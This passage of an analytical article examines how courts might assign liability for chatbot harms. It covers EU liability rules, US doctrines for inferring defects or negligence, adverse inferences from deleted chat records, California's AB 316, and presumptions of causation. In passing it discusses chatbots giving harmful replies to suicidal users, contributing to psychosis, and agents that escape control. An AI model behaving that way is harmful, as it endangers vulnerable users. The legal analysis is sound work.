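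Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and needs less regulation. Commissioner Virkkunen has also argued that the Act is enough to handle autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that some members see gaps in the law, including Axel Voss, a German on the centre-right.

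Kokalari's argument for waiting to see how the existing rules work is reasonable, since no court has applied the new product directive yet. But the AI Act provides for fines and orders, not compensation, so it can't replace a liability law. The product directive wouldn't fill the gap that van Sparrentak described either, because Hugging Face, as a company, can't claim under it, and a developer has a defence if it never put the model on the market or into service. Reviving the 2022 text unchanged might not help much with escaped agents, because its disclosure rule applied only to high-risk systems.

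### Inferring a defect from a malfunction

American law has no general presumption for complex technology, but courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect from an accident. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of product liability law, the jury may do so if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and wasn't caused solely by something else. The claimant doesn't have to identify what was wrong with the product.

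In *Speller v. Sears, Roebuck* (2003), the family of a woman who died in a house fire blamed faulty wiring in her refrigerator. The defendants said the fire had started on the stove. New York's highest court let the case go to a jury because the family's experts had given detailed reasons for ruling out the stove. If the jury believed the experts, it could infer that the refrigerator was defective.

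The inference works because a sound refrigerator almost never catches fire, but even a carefully built chatbot will occasionally produce a terrible reply. Suppose a good model fails in one of every 100,000 conversations with suicidal users, and a defective model fails in one of every 1,000. In a week with a million such conversations, the good model produces about ten failures and the defective one about 1,000. The good model has less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting through the week without a failure. The fact that at least one user received a terrible reply is therefore almost no evidence of which model the developer released.

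In 10,000 random trials, the defective model would fail about ten times and the good one would probably not fail at all, so a test could easily tell them apart. But a claimant who can run that test would have direct evidence of the failure rate and would hardly need the inference.

A claimant could argue instead that the single reply was a manufacturing defect, meaning a departure from the product's intended design. Each reply would be like one bottle from a factory, and a bottle that explodes is defective however rarely that happens. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models could serve as the intended design. The argument suits rare failures, but it would make developers strictly liable for nearly every harmful reply that broke their own guidelines. They could respond by making the guidelines vaguer. A court might also find that the product is the model, not the reply.

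### Inferring carelessness from an accident

*Res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", is a similar rule for negligence. It comes from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what the warehouse workers had done wrong, but the court allowed negligence to be inferred from the accident itself, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows unless somebody has been careless.

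California's version has three conditions. The accident must be of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the injured person must not have contributed to it by a voluntary act. If the claimant meets all three, the court presumes negligence until the defendant offers evidence that it was careful. After that, the jury can still infer negligence, but it must weigh the defendant's evidence.

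California's courts have used the rule to help people who could not know what had happened to them. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient had his appendix removed and woke up with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious, so he couldn't identify who had hurt him. The state's Supreme Court let him use the rule against all the doctors and nurses involved, which put pressure on them to explain what had happened.

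Someone injured by a closed model is in a similar position, and the developer's control of the weights helps to meet the second condition. But the user wrote half the conversation, so the developer will dispute the third, especially if the user got around the model's safeguards. The first condition is the main obstacle, because even a careful developer's model sometimes fails.

Adam Raine's parents might do better by applying the rule to the monitoring software. If OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and nobody responded, that failure resembles a barrel falling from a window more than a single bad reply does. Chance might explain one missed alert, but probably not hundreds in a row. OpenAI could answer that its scores were never meant to alert anybody.

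### Records that the developer lost

Courts can also let a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, which lawyers call an adverse inference. In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have kept a record because it was in a lawsuit or expected one, lost the record by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it from another source.

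If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the missing records. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the records were unfavourable to the party that lost them only after finding that it intended to deprive its opponent of them. Even extreme carelessness isn't enough. In the most severe cases, the judge can enter judgment against that party after making the same finding.

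That requirement is hard for an outsider to meet, because evidence of intent is usually inside the company too. A developer that deletes chats after 30 days can say it was protecting users' privacy, and this will often be true. If the judge applies Rule 37(e), the news publishers seeking sanctions against OpenAI would have to prove intent to get the jury instruction they want on deleted chats. In the Tesla crash case, Judge Bloom found too little evidence of intent.

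The rule doesn't cover chats that a developer erased before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit. A family that learns of a chatbot's role six months after a death may find that the conversations are already gone. If the family immediately writes to the developer asking it to keep the account's records, the model version and the system prompt, the developer will find it harder to claim that any later deletion was routine.

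State courts have their own rules. In California, where the Raines are suing, a judge can tell jurors that if a party intentionally concealed or destroyed evidence, the jurors may decide that the evidence would have been unfavourable to that party.

An adverse inference replaces missing evidence about one conversation much better than missing evidence about how often a model fails. If a developer destroyed a user's last conversation, jurors can sensibly assume that the chatbot wrote something harmful in it. If the developer destroyed a billion ordinary chats, jurors could assume that these contained evidence of failures, but they would still have to guess whether the failure rate, the number that matters most, was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000.

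### California's rule on autonomous AI

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to an employer that used a hiring model as well as to the company that built it.

Claimants still have to prove their case under this law, because it doesn't create a presumption. Defendants can dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and blame other people. A developer whose model fails once in a million conversations can no longer argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have predicted the harmful reply. In a negligence case, that argument may work nearly as well as the one the law rules out. Adam Raine also died before the law took effect, and California's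 laws generally don't apply retroactively, so OpenAI could dispute whether the law covers his case.

### Who should pay when nobody can be sure

Developers object that presumptions will make them pay for harm they didn't cause. Defenders reply that developers hold the evidence and can use it to clear themselves. The strength of each argument depends on how often a wrongly accused developer can do so.

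Suppose 100 people with psychosis sue a developer whose chatbot contributed to 30 of their illnesses, and none can prove that the chatbot contributed. Without a presumption of causation, all 100 lose, including the 30 who deserve compensation. With a presumption, the developer must rebut each claim or pay. If it rebuts 80% of the 70 unfounded claims and 10% of the 30 sound ones, it pays 27 people who deserve compensation and 14 who don't. If it rebuts only 20% of the unfounded claims, the number it pays wrongly rises to 56.

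Defenders of a presumption against the developer are mostly right when the question is whether the product was defective, because the developer has the test results, the preserved model and the comparisons between versions. If these show that the product was reasonably safe, producing them costs the developer much less than losing the case. Unlike the English presumption about computers in the Post Office cases, this presumption puts the burden on the side that has the records.

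The reply is much weaker on causation. A developer's servers hold a record of what the student in Cologne typed, but not of how she slept, what drugs she took or whether her mother had the same illness. Her medical records might not establish what caused her illness either. When neither side can find out the cause, a presumption only decides who pays. A court could reduce this problem by presuming a defect readily but presuming the causal link only on evidence such as the timing of particular replies. Article 10 allows this because it treats defect and causation separately.

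There is still an argument for making the developer pay in uncertain cases, since only the developer could have run a large trial beforehand, and it can spread the cost across millions of customers through prices or insurance. But that would raise prices for people the product helps, and a developer might withdraw a chatbot from vulnerable users who benefit from it.

Small companies have a better objection than the large developers do. Januschewsky, who is about to release an email app, argues that the product directive matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act. A two-person company that sells a wellness chatbot built on OpenAI's API is the manufacturer of that chatbot but has only black-box access to the underlying model, so it could face a presumption of defect without the evidence to rebut it. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, so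 an injured user could sue OpenAI as well. The small company could try to recover any damages it paid from OpenAI, but it might have to prove from outside that the closed model was at fault.
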